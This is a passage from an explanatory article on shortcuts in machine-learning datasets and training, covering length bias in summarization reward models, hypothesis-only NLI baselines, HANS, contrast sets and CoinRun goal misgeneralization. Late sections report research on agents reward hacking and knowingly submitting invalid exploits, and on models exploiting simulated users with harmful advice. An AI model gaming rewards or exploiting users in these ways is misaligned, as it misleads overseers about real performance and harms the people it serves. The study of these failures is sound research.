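| 2020 | 50% | 73% (0.46) | 77% (0.54) |

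The researchers agreed with each other about as often in both years, but they agreed with labelers far more often in the later year. The 77 percent comes from comparisons between the smaller imitator's summaries and excludes cases where either person was indifferent. Stiennon and colleagues estimate 73 percent agreement over the whole training set.

Researchers and labelers can agree often and still share a bias. On those same summaries, picking the longer one matched the labelers' choice 54.4 percent of the time and the researchers' 55.5 percent. If this slight preference for length is a mistake, comparing the two groups' choices won't reveal it.

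### An unexplained reversal

The case for switching to Reddit includes a puzzling discrepancy. In 2019, lead-3 beat the TL;DR references 97 percent of the time, but in 2020, extractive baselines did poorly on the same collection. On news, both groups of labelers preferred lead-3 to the references, so the 2020 labelers had no general objection to copied openings.

Different baselines may be part of the answer. The 2019 baseline copied three sentences, up to a limit of 75 tokens. In Stiennon and colleagues' printed examples, the extractive baselines are the post's title and its first two sentences. One of these two-sentence summaries contains only a greeting to Reddit and a statement that the poster has been happily dating for a year. It omits the post's subject, which is a boyfriend who plays too many video games.

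The larger 2020 reward model scored the reference above the first two sentences 73.8 percent of the time, but above the first three only 56.4 percent. Adding the third sentence therefore removes most of the reference's advantage, at least as measured by a reward model that somewhat favors length. But the references won only 3 percent of the time in 2019, so a large gap remains to be explained.

Filtering also improved the reference summaries. The 2019 collection included summaries like "Emma music gud yes very love magic", which the 2020 team would have dropped as too short. Filtering cut the set from 287,790 posts to 123,169. The reward model scored the rejected summaries more than 0.5 lower on average, so removing them would raise the average reference score by about 0.3.

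The estimated effect of filtering seems too small to explain the reversal. If each labeler in 2019 independently preferred lead-3 to the references with probability 0.9, majority votes of three would produce the 97 percent, and the log odds of a single labeler preferring lead-3 would be 2.2. The comparison is rough, because the reward model reflects the preferences of the 2020 labelers. But the effect of filtering would have to be several times larger than estimated to explain the reversal alone.

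The instructions may have had a bigger effect. The 2019 instructions for TL;DR listed only one fault, which was adding information that isn't in the text. A summary copied from the post's opening can't have that fault, but people summarizing their own lives can easily mention something they left out of the post. The 2020 instructions put the essence of the post first, clarity second and accuracy third, and also asked for concision.

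The labelers in the two papers also had different training and pay. We can't separate the labelers' effect from that of the instructions, because the team changed both at once, along with the filtering, the length limit and the baseline. A fairly inexpensive experiment could separate them by showing the same pairs of lead-3 and reference summaries to both kinds of labelers, under both sets of instructions, with and without filtered references.

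These two case reports show that training on human feedback can turn a model that rarely copies into one that mostly does, and that graders can strongly prefer its summaries to human-written ones. They don't show how often this happens or which of the 2020 changes prevented it. Individual runs were also noisy. On TL;DR in 2019, the model trained on 60,000 labels beat the one trained on 30,000 only 40 percent of the time.

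### The preference for length

One shortcut, favoring longer summaries, remained despite all the safeguards. Stiennon and colleagues asked labelers to improve summaries with small edits, then checked whether the reward model and other labelers preferred the edited versions. When the edit made the summary longer, the larger reward model scored it higher 89.2 percent of the time, and people preferred it 88.6 percent of the time. When the edit made it shorter, the figures were 66.0 percent for the reward model and 76.2 percent for people. These figures come from the appendix, and the main text gives 62.6 and 76.4 percent for the shorter edits. By both sets of figures, the reward model undervalued improvements that shortened the summary.

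Cruder tests showed the same weakness. In one, the larger reward model scored a post's title repeated twice higher than the title alone about 42 percent of the time.

The Reddit data also introduced a new heuristic, which is to favor summaries that ask for advice. About two-thirds of the posts concern relationships, and many end with such a request. The researchers added "What should I do?" to summaries from a forum for embarrassing anecdotes, where people aren't asking for advice. The smaller reward model scored the version with the pointless question higher about two-thirds of the time, and the larger one did so about a quarter of the time.

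The team also deliberately over-optimized some summarizers against an earlier reward model. Labelers liked the summaries better at first and then much less, even as the predicted reward kept rising. The worst examples are long, rude and ungrammatical, and most end by begging for help. The summarizer had apparently learned to write an exaggerated version of a post asking for advice.

Even so, TL;DR was the better choice if the worry is that length can stand in for quality. On summaries from a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate CNN/Daily Mail summaries, always picking the longer one matched a labeler's choice 62.4 percent of the time. Two labelers agreed with each other only 66.9 percent of the time, so a reward model that had learned more than length had little room to score higher. For the equivalent TL;DR model, the figures were 56.9 and 70.8 percent. If agreement between labelers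 is a rough ceiling on accuracy, the gap between the length heuristic and the ceiling is 27 percent of the gap between chance and the ceiling on CNN/Daily Mail, and 67 percent on TL;DR.

### Later work on the same data

TL;DR became a standard dataset for training on human preferences, and researchers using it have repeatedly had to deal with length. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) describes the dataset as a controlled setting for measuring overoptimization, and adjusts part of the reward for length so that the model can't raise its reward by writing more. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (2025) uses a language model as the judge, with a prompt that discourages favoring long answers. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) caps summaries at 50 tokens and still measures success against the summaries Reddit users wrote.

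Those references are easy to beat. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) hired experienced annotators to write new summaries of at most 48 tokens, and evaluators preferred these to the Reddit summaries 72 percent of the time. A model can therefore beat the original references comfortably and still write worse summaries than a competent person.

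Scheurer and colleagues used the 2020 team's dataset and filtering, and cited that team's work as evidence that TL;DR is a "more realistic" task than CNN/Daily Mail. The 2020 argument was mostly about extractive baselines, so it didn't rule out other heuristics. In Scheurer and colleagues' method, a language model wrote five revisions of a summary in response to human criticism, then chose the one that best followed the criticism. Evaluators preferred the model's choice to a randomly chosen revision 56 percent of the time, but they preferred the longest revision to a random one 65 percent of the time.

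## Baselines that see only part of the input

Some shortcuts, such as copying the opening, are easy to think of. Others exist only as patterns across thousands of items, so nobody would notice them by reading the items one at a time. To find these, researchers withhold a part of the input that a correct solution should need, train a model called a *partial-input baseline* on the rest, and see how well it does. Xing and colleagues built one by training a summarizer on sentence positions without any text.

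The best-known results come from *natural language inference* (NLI). In this task, a system reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open (labeled "neutral"). A model that sees only the hypothesis should do no better than one that always gives the most common label.

### How crowd workers gave away the labels

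The Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI) has more than half a million pairs of sentences. Its makers showed crowd workers a photo caption and asked for three new sentences: one that was definitely true given the caption, one that might be true and one that was definitely false.

*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) gives a typical example of a caption with three sentences about it, one true, one possibly true and one false. In the caption, a woman selling bamboo sticks is talking to two men on a loading dock. The true sentence is that at least three people are on the dock, which leaves out their sex and makes the number less exact. The possibly true sentence adds a motive, that the woman is selling the sticks to help support her family. The false one adds a "not", denying that she takes money for the sticks.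 Someone who had never seen the caption could make a good guess at which sentence was which.

Gururangan and colleagues call such patterns *annotation artifacts*, and suggest that workers adopted them to write quickly. Entailed hypotheses use general words like "animal", "instrument" and "outdoors". Neutral ones add details ("tall", "sad", "favorite") or reasons ("because"), which also makes them longer. Contradictions use "nobody" and "no", or say that someone is sleeping, which rules out almost any activity in a photo. The instructions may also have contributed to these patterns. In their worked example, about two dogs running through a field, the true sentence mentions animals outdoors and the neutral one describes puppies running to catch a stick.

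To measure how much these habits reveal about the labels, the researchers trained a simple classifier that counts words and word pairs and never sees the premise. It labeled 67.0 percent of SNLI's test items correctly, compared with 34.3 percent for always choosing the most common label. On the two test sets of MultiNLI, a successor with text from more genres, the classifier scored 53.9 and 52.3 percent, against about 35 percent for the most common label. Removing a few words wouldn't fix this, because none of the five words most closely tied to contradiction in SNLI appears in more than 3.2 percent of the contradictions.

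Gururangan and colleagues then labeled the test items that the hypothesis-only classifier got right "easy" and the rest "hard", and tested three leading NLI models on them. The best model scored 86.5 percent on SNLI overall, 93.4 percent on the easy items and 72.7 percent on the hard ones. They concluded that the models rely heavily on artifacts. That may be so, but the hard items could also be harder for other reasons, such as ambiguous wording. The best model also got most of the hard items right, while the hypothesis-only classifier scores zero on them by construction, so the model must have been using something else as well.

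### Ten datasets built in three ways

In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) ran a neural version of the test on ten datasets. Workers had written the hypotheses for two datasets and had only labeled pairs from other sources for five. Researchers had converted the other three automatically from datasets for different language tasks.

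| Dataset | Source of the pairs | Size | Most common label | Hypothesis only | Best full-input system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Workers wrote hypotheses | 550,000 | 34.3 | 69.0 | 89.3 |
| MultiNLI | Workers wrote hypotheses | 425,000 | 35.5 | 55.5 | 80.6 |
| JOCI | Workers labeled pairs | 30,000 | 57.3 | 62.6 | not given |
| SciTail | Workers labeled pairs | 25,000 | 60.0 | 66.6 | 77.3 |
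| SICK | Workers labeled pairs | 10,000 | 56.9 | 56.9 | 84.6 |
| MPE | Workers labeled pairs | 10,000 | 42.4 | 42.4 | 56.3 |
| Add-one RTE | Workers labeled pairs | 5,000 | 85.3 | 85.3 | 92.2 |
| SPR | Converted | 150,000 | 65.4 | 86.6 | 80.6 |
| FN+ | Converted | 150,000 | 57.5 | 61.1 | 80.5 |
| DPR | Converted | 3,400 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 49.5 |

The scores are percentages of items labeled correctly, and the last column shows results as of 2018. The hypothesis-only model beat always guessing the most common label on six of the ten datasets, and on SPR it beat every published system that read both sentences. The gains, relative to the most common label's score, were largest where workers wrote the hypotheses. On SNLI, the model closed 63 percent of the gap between the most common label and the best system.

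Poliak and colleagues saw no general trend by how the datasets were built, and the model succeeded on them for different reasons. In FN+, a program made the hypotheses by replacing a word in a sentence with a possible paraphrase. Bad paraphrases often broke the grammar, so the model could detect them without the original sentence. Of 50 hypotheses it correctly marked as not entailed, 20 percent were grammatical, compared with 88 percent of 50 it correctly marked as entailed. SPR includes questions such as whether a participant in an event was sentient. The model could get these right using the fact that experts are sentient and campaigns aren't. This is real knowledge of the world, but it makes the premise unnecessary.

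The four datasets where the model gained nothing are also the four smallest, with 10,000 pairs or fewer. The model gave the most common label every time on all four. These datasets may be free of artifacts, or the model may have had too few examples to learn them. The DPR result is even less informative, because systems that read both sentences also did no better than chance on it.

### Stories, passages and multiple choice

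Researchers soon found similar problems in other tasks. In the Story Cloze task, a system reads a four-sentence story and picks the better of two endings. Poliak and colleagues recount that Roy Schwartz and colleagues got the best results of 2017 with a simple classifier that ignored the story and looked mainly at the writing style of the endings. In 2018, Kaushik and Lipton trained reading comprehension models without the passage or without the question. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2020), a survey of such methods, reports that on several datasets these models outperformed the best systems that had the full input.

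The problem persists with newer models. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to pick the right answer from the choices alone. It scored 39 percent on MMLU, a collection of exam questions with four choices each, where chance is 25 percent. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version with ten choices, it scored 41 percent, even though chance is only 10 percent. On MMMU-Pro, which asks questions about images, it scored 51 percent without the image or the question, and chance is again 10 percent.

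Models that can reason at length also do well when they see only the answer choices, even without training on them. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) tested 12 language models this way, and GPT-5 answered 55.7 percent of a set of grade-school science questions correctly. The written reasoning of three of the other models suggests that they often inferred the question from the choices. When a model guessed the question and answered correctly, its guess matched the real question 83 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent when it answered incorrectly. This evidence is suggestive rather than conclusive, because the models may have seen some of the questions in training and written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer.

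In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) therefore count an item as having a shortcut only if models can answer it from the choices alone and their guess at the question is wrong. They illustrate the difference with a question whose choices are a soda can, Styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine. A model could pick the soda can because it's the only drink, or it could notice that the other three don't break down, infer that the question is about recycling, and answer that question. By this stricter count, 12 percent of MMLU items and 31 percent of items in HellaSwag, a test of common sense, have shortcuts. Dropping the flagged items left the ranking of ten models unchanged.

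That ranking result is reassuring for anyone choosing between models, but much less so for an experimenter who wants to know what a single model learned, because all ten could be using the same shortcut. Whether inferring the question counts as a shortcut also depends on the intended objective. A model that can reconstruct a science question and answer it does know some science. But if the experiment tests whether the model follows the question it was given, a correct answer without the question is still a problem.

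The two methods also give different results. *BenchMarker* flags 12 percent of MMLU-Pro, the same as MMLU, while Chandak and colleagues' trained classifier finds far more signal in MMLU-Pro than in MMLU after adjusting for chance. A prompted model judges one item at a time, so it can't learn, for instance, that the wrong answers in a dataset share a style. An experiment that trains on the data needs the trained baseline because training can pick up such patterns.

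A newer case is *failure attribution*, in which a model acting as judge reads the log of an AI agent's failed run and picks the step that caused the failure. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that picking the last step every time is almost always right on benchmarks where few failures have a real decisive step, because the label then usually marks where the agent gave up. On τ-bench, which tests agents on jobs such as airline bookings, only 11.1 percent of failures had a decisive step that the researchers could verify by replaying the run. When they scored only the verified failures, rules that pick a step by its position did little better than chance.

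### When language models write the data

Having language models write the items, to avoid the habits of hurried crowd workers, has so far made things worse. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, gave GPT-4, Llama-2 and Mistral the instructions SNLI's crowd workers had received and a third of the captions from SNLI's training set. Hypothesis-only classifiers trained on the models' sentences scored between 86 and 96 percent, compared with 72 percent on the human-written sentences.

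The language models were much more repetitive than people. GPT-4 so often contradicted a caption by putting its subjects in a swimming pool that "swimming" appears in roughly a third of its contradictions. For each of the three models, ten well-chosen words were enough to classify more than 60 percent of the hypotheses. The authors checked 300 of GPT-4's pairs by hand and agreed with 94.3 percent of the labels, slightly more than for SNLI. So a dataset can pass a careful inspection of individual items and still be nearly solvable without the premise.

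These are 2023 models, and newer ones may well vary their writing more. But the benchmarks that Chandak and colleagues examined show a similar pattern. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the extra wrong answers in MMLU-Pro. A language model wrote all the questions and choices in an imitation of MMLU made with the tool YourBench, and the choices-only classifier scored 61 percent on it, compared with 39 percent on the original MMLU.

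Repairing a benchmark can also make its shortcuts easier to exploit. GoldenSwag is a subset of HellaSwag that was selected to reduce how often models could answer without seeing the question. In its own evaluation, prompted models did so less often than on HellaSwag. But a classifier that Chandak and colleagues trained to answer without the question scored 93 percent on GoldenSwag, compared with 87 percent on HellaSwag.

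### How to run the test

*Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) sets out the basic procedure in four steps. Later work has added some practical details.

1. **Choose what to withhold.** It should be something a correct solution can't do without, such as the premise, the question or the image. Run a separate test for each such part, because the clue could be in any of them.
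2. **Remove it from every item**, in both the training set and the test set. If a dataset has no training set, split the test set in half, as Chandak and colleagues did. Items made from the same source belong on the same side of the split.
3. **Train a new model on what remains.** A word-counting classifier is quick and easy to inspect, but a neural model may find patterns it misses. Prompting alone can miss a lot: Qwen3-4B scored 23 percent on MMLU-Pro's choices when prompted and 41 percent after training.
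4. **Test it on the reduced test set.** Compare its score with that of the most common label, and with that of a model trained on the full input.

Step 3 calls for a new model because a model trained on full inputs may behave oddly when part of the input is missing. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) point out in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* that its answers then can't show whether it normally uses the missing part. Song and Park (2026) suggest in *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* that an experimenter who can only prompt a model replace each word of the question with a mask symbol instead of deleting it, so that at least the format stays the same.

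The right comparison in step 4 is the accuracy of always guessing the most common label, not one divided by the number of labels. A hypothesis-only score of 85.3 percent on Add-one RTE is not alarming, because 85.3 percent of the items have the same label. On SNLI, a score of 69.0 percent is a serious problem, because always guessing the most common label gets 34.3 percent.

It also helps to check which items each model gets right. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) compared GPT-4.1 with a classifier that read only the current step of an agent's log. Each found 82 of 163 failures, but they had only 36 of these in common. The classifier did better on errors that researchers had inserted into the logs (65.7 against 48.1 percent), and GPT-4.1 did better on errors the agents had made themselves (54.5 against 20.0 percent). The totals matched because of the benchmark's mix of the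 two kinds of error. An experimenter who saw only the totals might have concluded that GPT-4.1 was doing nothing more than the classifier.

If the baseline does well, the simplest remedy is sometimes to change the format. Chandak and colleagues had models write their own answers without seeing the choices, and a second model checked each answer against the correct one. On hard math problems, these checks agreed almost perfectly with exact grading (0.97 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), while multiple choice scored 0.26. A less drastic change is to show models the choices only after they have finished reasoning. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks and found that multiple choice remained a good proxy for performance under this condition.

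### A failed baseline doesn't clear a dataset

Feng and colleagues' main point is that a low score from a partial-input baseline proves little. They show this with a doctored version of SNLI, in which they put one code word in each premise and another in each hypothesis. The pair of code words determines the label:

| | Hypothesis has B | Hypothesis has D | Hypothesis has F |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Premise has A** | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
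| **Premise has C** | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| **Premise has E** | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Each label appears once in every row and every column. If the nine combinations are equally common, knowing one code word leaves all three labels at probability 1/3, so a model that sees only one of the sentences can't use its code word to predict the label. A model that sees both can look up the label from the two code words and score 100 percent without understanding either sentence.

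Feng and colleagues also looked for a milder case in the real SNLI, since nobody would build a dataset like that by accident. They gave a hypothesis-only model one extra word, the last noun of the premise, and its accuracy rose from 70.1 to 74.6 percent, a gain equal to 15 percent of the items it had been getting wrong. In one of these items, the hypothesis is that a young boy is crying and the extra word is "camera". With that word, the model correctly chose contradiction, probably because people in SNLI's captions tend to smile at cameras.

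Feng and colleagues treat the extra word as useless to a person, which seems too strong. In another of their examples, the word is "train" and the hypothesis is that a boy is playing with toys. The word does make toys somewhat more likely, so some of the 15 percent is probably reasonable inference from very little evidence. The code-word example doesn't depend on this and is enough to establish the logical point.

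A baseline can also fail because it has too little data, as perhaps happened on the four small datasets that Poliak and colleagues tested, or because it is too weak. The wrong answers in SWAG, a multiple-choice benchmark, were chosen to fool a set of partial-input classifiers, and BERT, a stronger model, then solved the benchmark easily from the full input. Feng and colleagues take this as a sign that the dataset may still have contained artifacts, though BERT may just have been better at the task.

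When a baseline fails, it rules out only the shortcuts that this kind of model could have learned from this part of the input with this much data. That's still useful, especially when the baseline is strong and the experimenter has run one on each part of the input.

### A model can leave a shortcut unused

The other objection concerns baselines that succeed. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, argue that a model trained on full inputs may learn to use the whole input even when part of it would have been enough. They took SNLI items that a weak model had labeled correctly, either from the hypothesis alone or by counting words, and edited the premise so that the correct label changed. In one item, the hypothesis is that a girl is riding her ox in a desert. The original premise has her walking the ox through a green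 field, and the edited one has her riding it in the Sahara. A model that relies only on the unchanged hypothesis will give the same answer as before, which is now wrong.

RoBERTa, a neural model trained on ordinary SNLI, was clearly using the premise. It got about 73 percent of 300 such edited items right on average, compared with 91 percent on the normal test. A word-counting model that saw both sentences got 16 percent. Some of RoBERTa's drop is probably due to ambiguity in the edited items, since a second annotator who didn't know the intended labels seems to have agreed with them only about 85 percent of the time.

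RoBERTa did not always use the premise enough. Srikanth and Rudinger write that accuracy was consistently above 70 percent, but in their own results RoBERTa scored 42 percent when the edit changed the correct label from neutral to entailment. Neutral hypotheses tend to contain the added details and motives that Gururangan and colleagues described, and these may have led the model to keep predicting neutral.

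Elazar and colleagues tested the same question on more datasets by replacing each premise with a random one from another item. An unrelated premise almost never entails or contradicts a hypothesis, so a model that had given one of those answers should change it. Models trained on RTE, an older NLI dataset, changed their answer at least 97 percent of the time, while models trained on MultiNLI did so only 47 to 82 percent of the time. The title of Srikanth and Rudinger's paper is therefore too general, because the answer depends on the dataset. The test is also fairly lenient, since a model that only checks whether the two sentences share words would pass it.

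Xu and Gao show how much a judge's score can depend on training. They studied 311 failed runs of ALFAgent, an agent that plays text games. The benchmark's makers had inserted one error into each run. As a side effect, the agent's written reasoning stopped right after the faulty step in 310 of the runs. A judge could therefore find the error by looking for the last step with any reasoning, without reading the reasoning itself. GPT-4.1, with no training on the benchmark, found 58.8 percent of the errors. Small models trained on the benchmark's labels found 99.7 to 100 percent.

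The researchers then added plausible reasoning to the steps after the error. The trained judges lost between 31 and 99 points, while GPT-4.1 lost 4 and Claude Sonnet 5 lost 9. All of them could have used the shortcut, but only the judges trained on the labels relied on it heavily.

Srikanth and Rudinger call partial-input baselines "agnostic warning signs", and that seems the right way to read a high baseline score. It doesn't prove that the full-input model uses the same shortcut, but it does mean that the model's ordinary test score can't rule that out. The warning deserves more weight when a model is trained on the task's own labels or rewards than when it is only prompted. Many alignment experiments train models this way, as was done with the ALFAgent judges.

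## Experiments that separate the shortcut from the objective

Researchers test whether a model uses an available shortcut by building cases where the shortcut and the intended objective lead to different answers, then checking which answer the model gives.

Take a heuristic for NLI: answer "entailed" if every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise, and "not entailed" otherwise. Crossing the heuristic's answer with the correct answer gives four kinds of item:

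| | Correct answer: entailed | Correct answer: not entailed |
|---|---|---|
| **Heuristic answers: entailed** | "The judge was paid by the actor", so "The actor paid the judge" | "The actor was paid by the judge", so "The actor paid the judge" |
| **Heuristic answers: not entailed** | "The judge was paid by the actor", so "Someone gave the judge money" | "The judge was paid by the actor", so "The actor refused to pay" |

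The heuristic gives the right answer in the top-left and bottom-right cells, so a model's accuracy there doesn't show which rule it follows. In the other two cells, a model that follows the heuristic is always wrong.

The cells where the rules agree are still needed as a control, because a model that fails in all four cells may just be bad at the task. A model that answers "entailed" to everything gives the same answers as a word-matcher in the top row, so they can be told apart only in the bottom row.

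### Making the heuristic fail

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built the HANS dataset to test for this heuristic and two narrower versions of it. One treats any unbroken run of words from the premise as entailed, so "The doctor near the actor danced" would entail "The actor danced". The other treats any complete grammatical unit in the premise as entailed, so "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would entail "The artist slept".

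For each heuristic, "Right for the Wrong Reasons" uses five sentence templates where the heuristic gives the right answer and five where it doesn't, with 1,000 premise-hypothesis pairs generated from each template. The nouns and verbs combine plausibly, so a model can't reject a hypothesis just because it is absurd.

They then trained four models on MultiNLI, including BERT, which scored 84 percent on the MultiNLI test set. On HANS, all four models were almost always correct when the heuristics gave the right answer, but mostly scored below 10 percent when the heuristics failed, where random guessing would score 50 percent. BERT scored 0 percent on pairs that swap subject and object, such as "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor".

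The difficulty of the sentences doesn't explain this. Crowd workers found HANS harder than MultiNLI, but they scored about the same whether the answer was "entailed" (75 percent) or not (77 percent). Linguists averaged 97 percent overall.

The training data is a more likely cause. MultiNLI's training set has 2,158 pairs that support the word-overlap heuristic and only 261 that contradict it. In 133 of those 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, so a model could classify them correctly by adding a second heuristic about negation and keeping the first.

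When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training set, enlarging it by about 8 percent, most of the models did very well on HANS, and BERT's MultiNLI score didn't drop. But the models might have memorized the templates, so the researchers also tested them on templates left out of training. BERT seems to have replaced one shortcut with another. In this test it scored 0 percent on passive sentences that entail the hypothesis, probably because the added data included many passives that don't.

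### Balancing the cues

Another way to separate the shortcut from the objective is to balance the test so that the shortcut scores exactly at chance. *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019) does this for a task in which the system is given a claim, a reason and two statements called warrants, and has to pick the warrant that makes the reason support the claim. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right warrant is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do.

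BERT's best run out of 20 scored 77 percent, three points below the average for people without training in the task. But its best run with the warrants alone scored 71 percent. The strongest single cue was the word "not". In 64 percent of items, only one warrant contains it, and picking that warrant is right in 61 percent of those items.

Niven and Kao then added a copy of each item with the claim negated, which makes the other warrant correct. Any fixed rule that uses only the warrants gets exactly one item in each pair right. BERT, trained on the original items, averaged 50.4 percent on the balanced test, and its best run scored 53 percent.

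They conclude that BERT learned nothing about argument comprehension. That seems fair for a model trained on 1,210 examples of this task, but balancing removes only the cues found in the warrants alone. When they added negated items to the training data, performance rose above chance again, which they attribute to patterns that span claims and warrants.

### Contrast sets

HANS and the balanced test both target shortcuts that the researchers had already identified. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) proposes a method that depends less on knowing the shortcut in advance. People who know a dataset well make small edits to its test items, usually changing the correct answer. For instance, they turn a bad film review into a good one with a few edits such as changing "gags are copious" to "gags are hilarious". The edits preserve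 most of the item's style, including any artifacts, so a model that relies on those artifacts will tend to repeat its old answer.

They did this for ten datasets and tested a strong model of the time on each. Four of the results were:

| Dataset | Original items | Edited items | Whole set right |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb (film reviews) | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
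| DROP (reading with arithmetic) | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 38.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 |

The last column, *contrast consistency*, is the percentage of sets in which the model gets the original and every edited version right. If an edit reverses the correct answer, a rule unaffected by the edit can't get both versions right, so its consistency is zero.

Consistency also depends on accuracy, so low values are easy to misread. If the MC-TACO model's successes on original and edited items were unrelated, it would get both right only about 5 percent of the time (0.38 × 0.14). Its actual consistency is 8 percent, which *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?* (2023) calculates is higher than an equally accurate model would reach in 95.2 percent of cases.

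Researchers who took the test themselves did about equally well on original and edited film reviews (94.3 and 93.9 percent). On another dataset, Quoref, their score fell by 6.8 points, so the edits had made it somewhat harder, though the model's fell by 15.1. The method is quick, with most edits taking one to three minutes, but a drop in score doesn't identify the shortcut responsible.

### How current models do

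These scores describe models from 2019 and 2020. Developers rarely report NLI results for large language models, but *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) tested Llama 3.1 and Mistral models without instruction training. The models did poorly on HANS when the prompt had no worked examples, but the largest scored well above 70 percent when it had a few.

*Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) tested newer models by deleting every noun from NLI items. On MultiNLI, a fine-tuned RoBERTa kept 72 percent of its above-chance accuracy, while GPT-4o kept 56 percent, DeepSeek-V4-Pro 49 percent and Mistral Large 3 36 percent. This suggests that the prompted models rely more on what the sentences are about. But on RTE, RoBERTa kept 19 percent, less than GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so the contrast may be specific to MultiNLI.

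A model that can do a task properly may still take a shortcut. *BAITBENCH* (2026) gave seven frontier agents machine-learning tasks with optional exploits planted in them, and judged 57.1 percent of the runs to be reward hacking. Prompts that stressed validity lowered the rate by only 6.2 points, and agents often submitted exploits that they had recognized as invalid.

### Moving the coin

The same design can test what goal an agent has learned. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on the game CoinRun, where going right and getting the coin earned the same reward. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ran past it.

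They counted runs where the agent died or got stuck separately from runs where it missed the coin and reached the end, because only the second kind suggests that it was competently pursuing the wrong goal. They also worked out how often an agent that couldn't see the coin would touch it by accident. The trained agent missed the coin somewhat less often than such an agent would, so it may not have been completely indifferent to the coin.

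The agent's wrong goal could have been to go right or to reach the wall that always stood beside the coin in training. To distinguish the two, the experimenters made the wall passable. The agent went straight through in all 114 runs in which it reached the wall, which favors "go right".

Placing the coin at random in 2 percent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, and more random placement helped further. Shah and colleagues replicated the game and found that varying the coin's position within the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere. But in a maze game where the agent had to reach cheese in the top-right corner, it kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese's possible positions covered quite a large region. The 2 percent figure is therefore specific to CoinRun.

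It's somewhat surprising that 2 percent was enough, because an agent that always goes right loses at most 2 percent of the available reward, which puts little pressure on it to change during training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) addresses this by concentrating training on situations where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. This made agents more robust, although they still sometimes learned the wrong goal.

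### Planting a shortcut in a language model's training

Mishra and colleagues' always-A experiment is a close analogue of CoinRun for language models. The learned habit of choosing option A also carried over to questions outside math. On a small set of general exam questions, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 72 to 80 percent of the time, compared with 24 to 32 percent after training on shuffled options.

The researchers also asked the model to choose between earning money by killing people and earning it through honest work. The model chose killing in 84 percent of 50 samples when killing was option A, and in none when killing was option B. If they had tested it only with killing as option A, the result could have been mistaken for evidence of harmful values. After 200 more training steps on shuffled options, the model still chose killing 70 percent of the time when it was option A.

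In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) planted a shortcut in how an agent chooses its tools. They trained it on 500 factual questions, which benefit from web search, and 500 math problems, which benefit from running Python. In one version, every factual question began with a tag that looked like a web-index label. They then put the tag on new math problems, where searching doesn't help.

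On grade-school problems, the agent searched the web 40.1 percent of the time with the tag and 0.9 percent without it. For an agent trained without tags, the figures were 1.5 and 0.1 percent. The agent trained with tags was almost as accurate with the tag (83.0 percent) as without it (84.4 percent), so grading only the answers would probably not have revealed the shortcut.

Planting tags that resembled Python code on the math problems had no comparable effect. Yang and colleagues suggest this is because the agent got much better at the factual questions during training but barely improved on the math. But when they put the code-like tags on the factual questions, needless searching rose by at most 3.5 points, so the tag's meaning mattered too. The link between the effect and the agent's improvement is tentative because the experiments involved only two tools.

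In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) found that whether larger models are safer from shortcuts depends on the environment. They trained 11 models on simulated users, half of whom were pleased by advice that would harm them. A model could earn a high reward from these users by encouraging the harm or by giving safe advice in an appealing way. They measured how much more harmfully each model treated these users than the others.

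Larger models were less exploitative when they played a life coach (a rank correlation of −0.84 with size) but more exploitative when they were a general chatbot giving advice on risky behavior (+0.81).

The *shortcut rate* is a useful measure for all these experiments. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* defines it as the share of test items on which the model's answer matches the planted signal. Accuracy alone does not distinguish wrong answers that follow the signal from ordinary mistakes.

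### Avoid the shortcut or plant one?

An experimenter can choose a task where no easy shortcut works, as OpenAI tried to do by switching from summarizing news articles to summarizing Reddit posts. They can also train a model on a task with a known shortcut and add a test that shows whether the model learned it, as in CoinRun.

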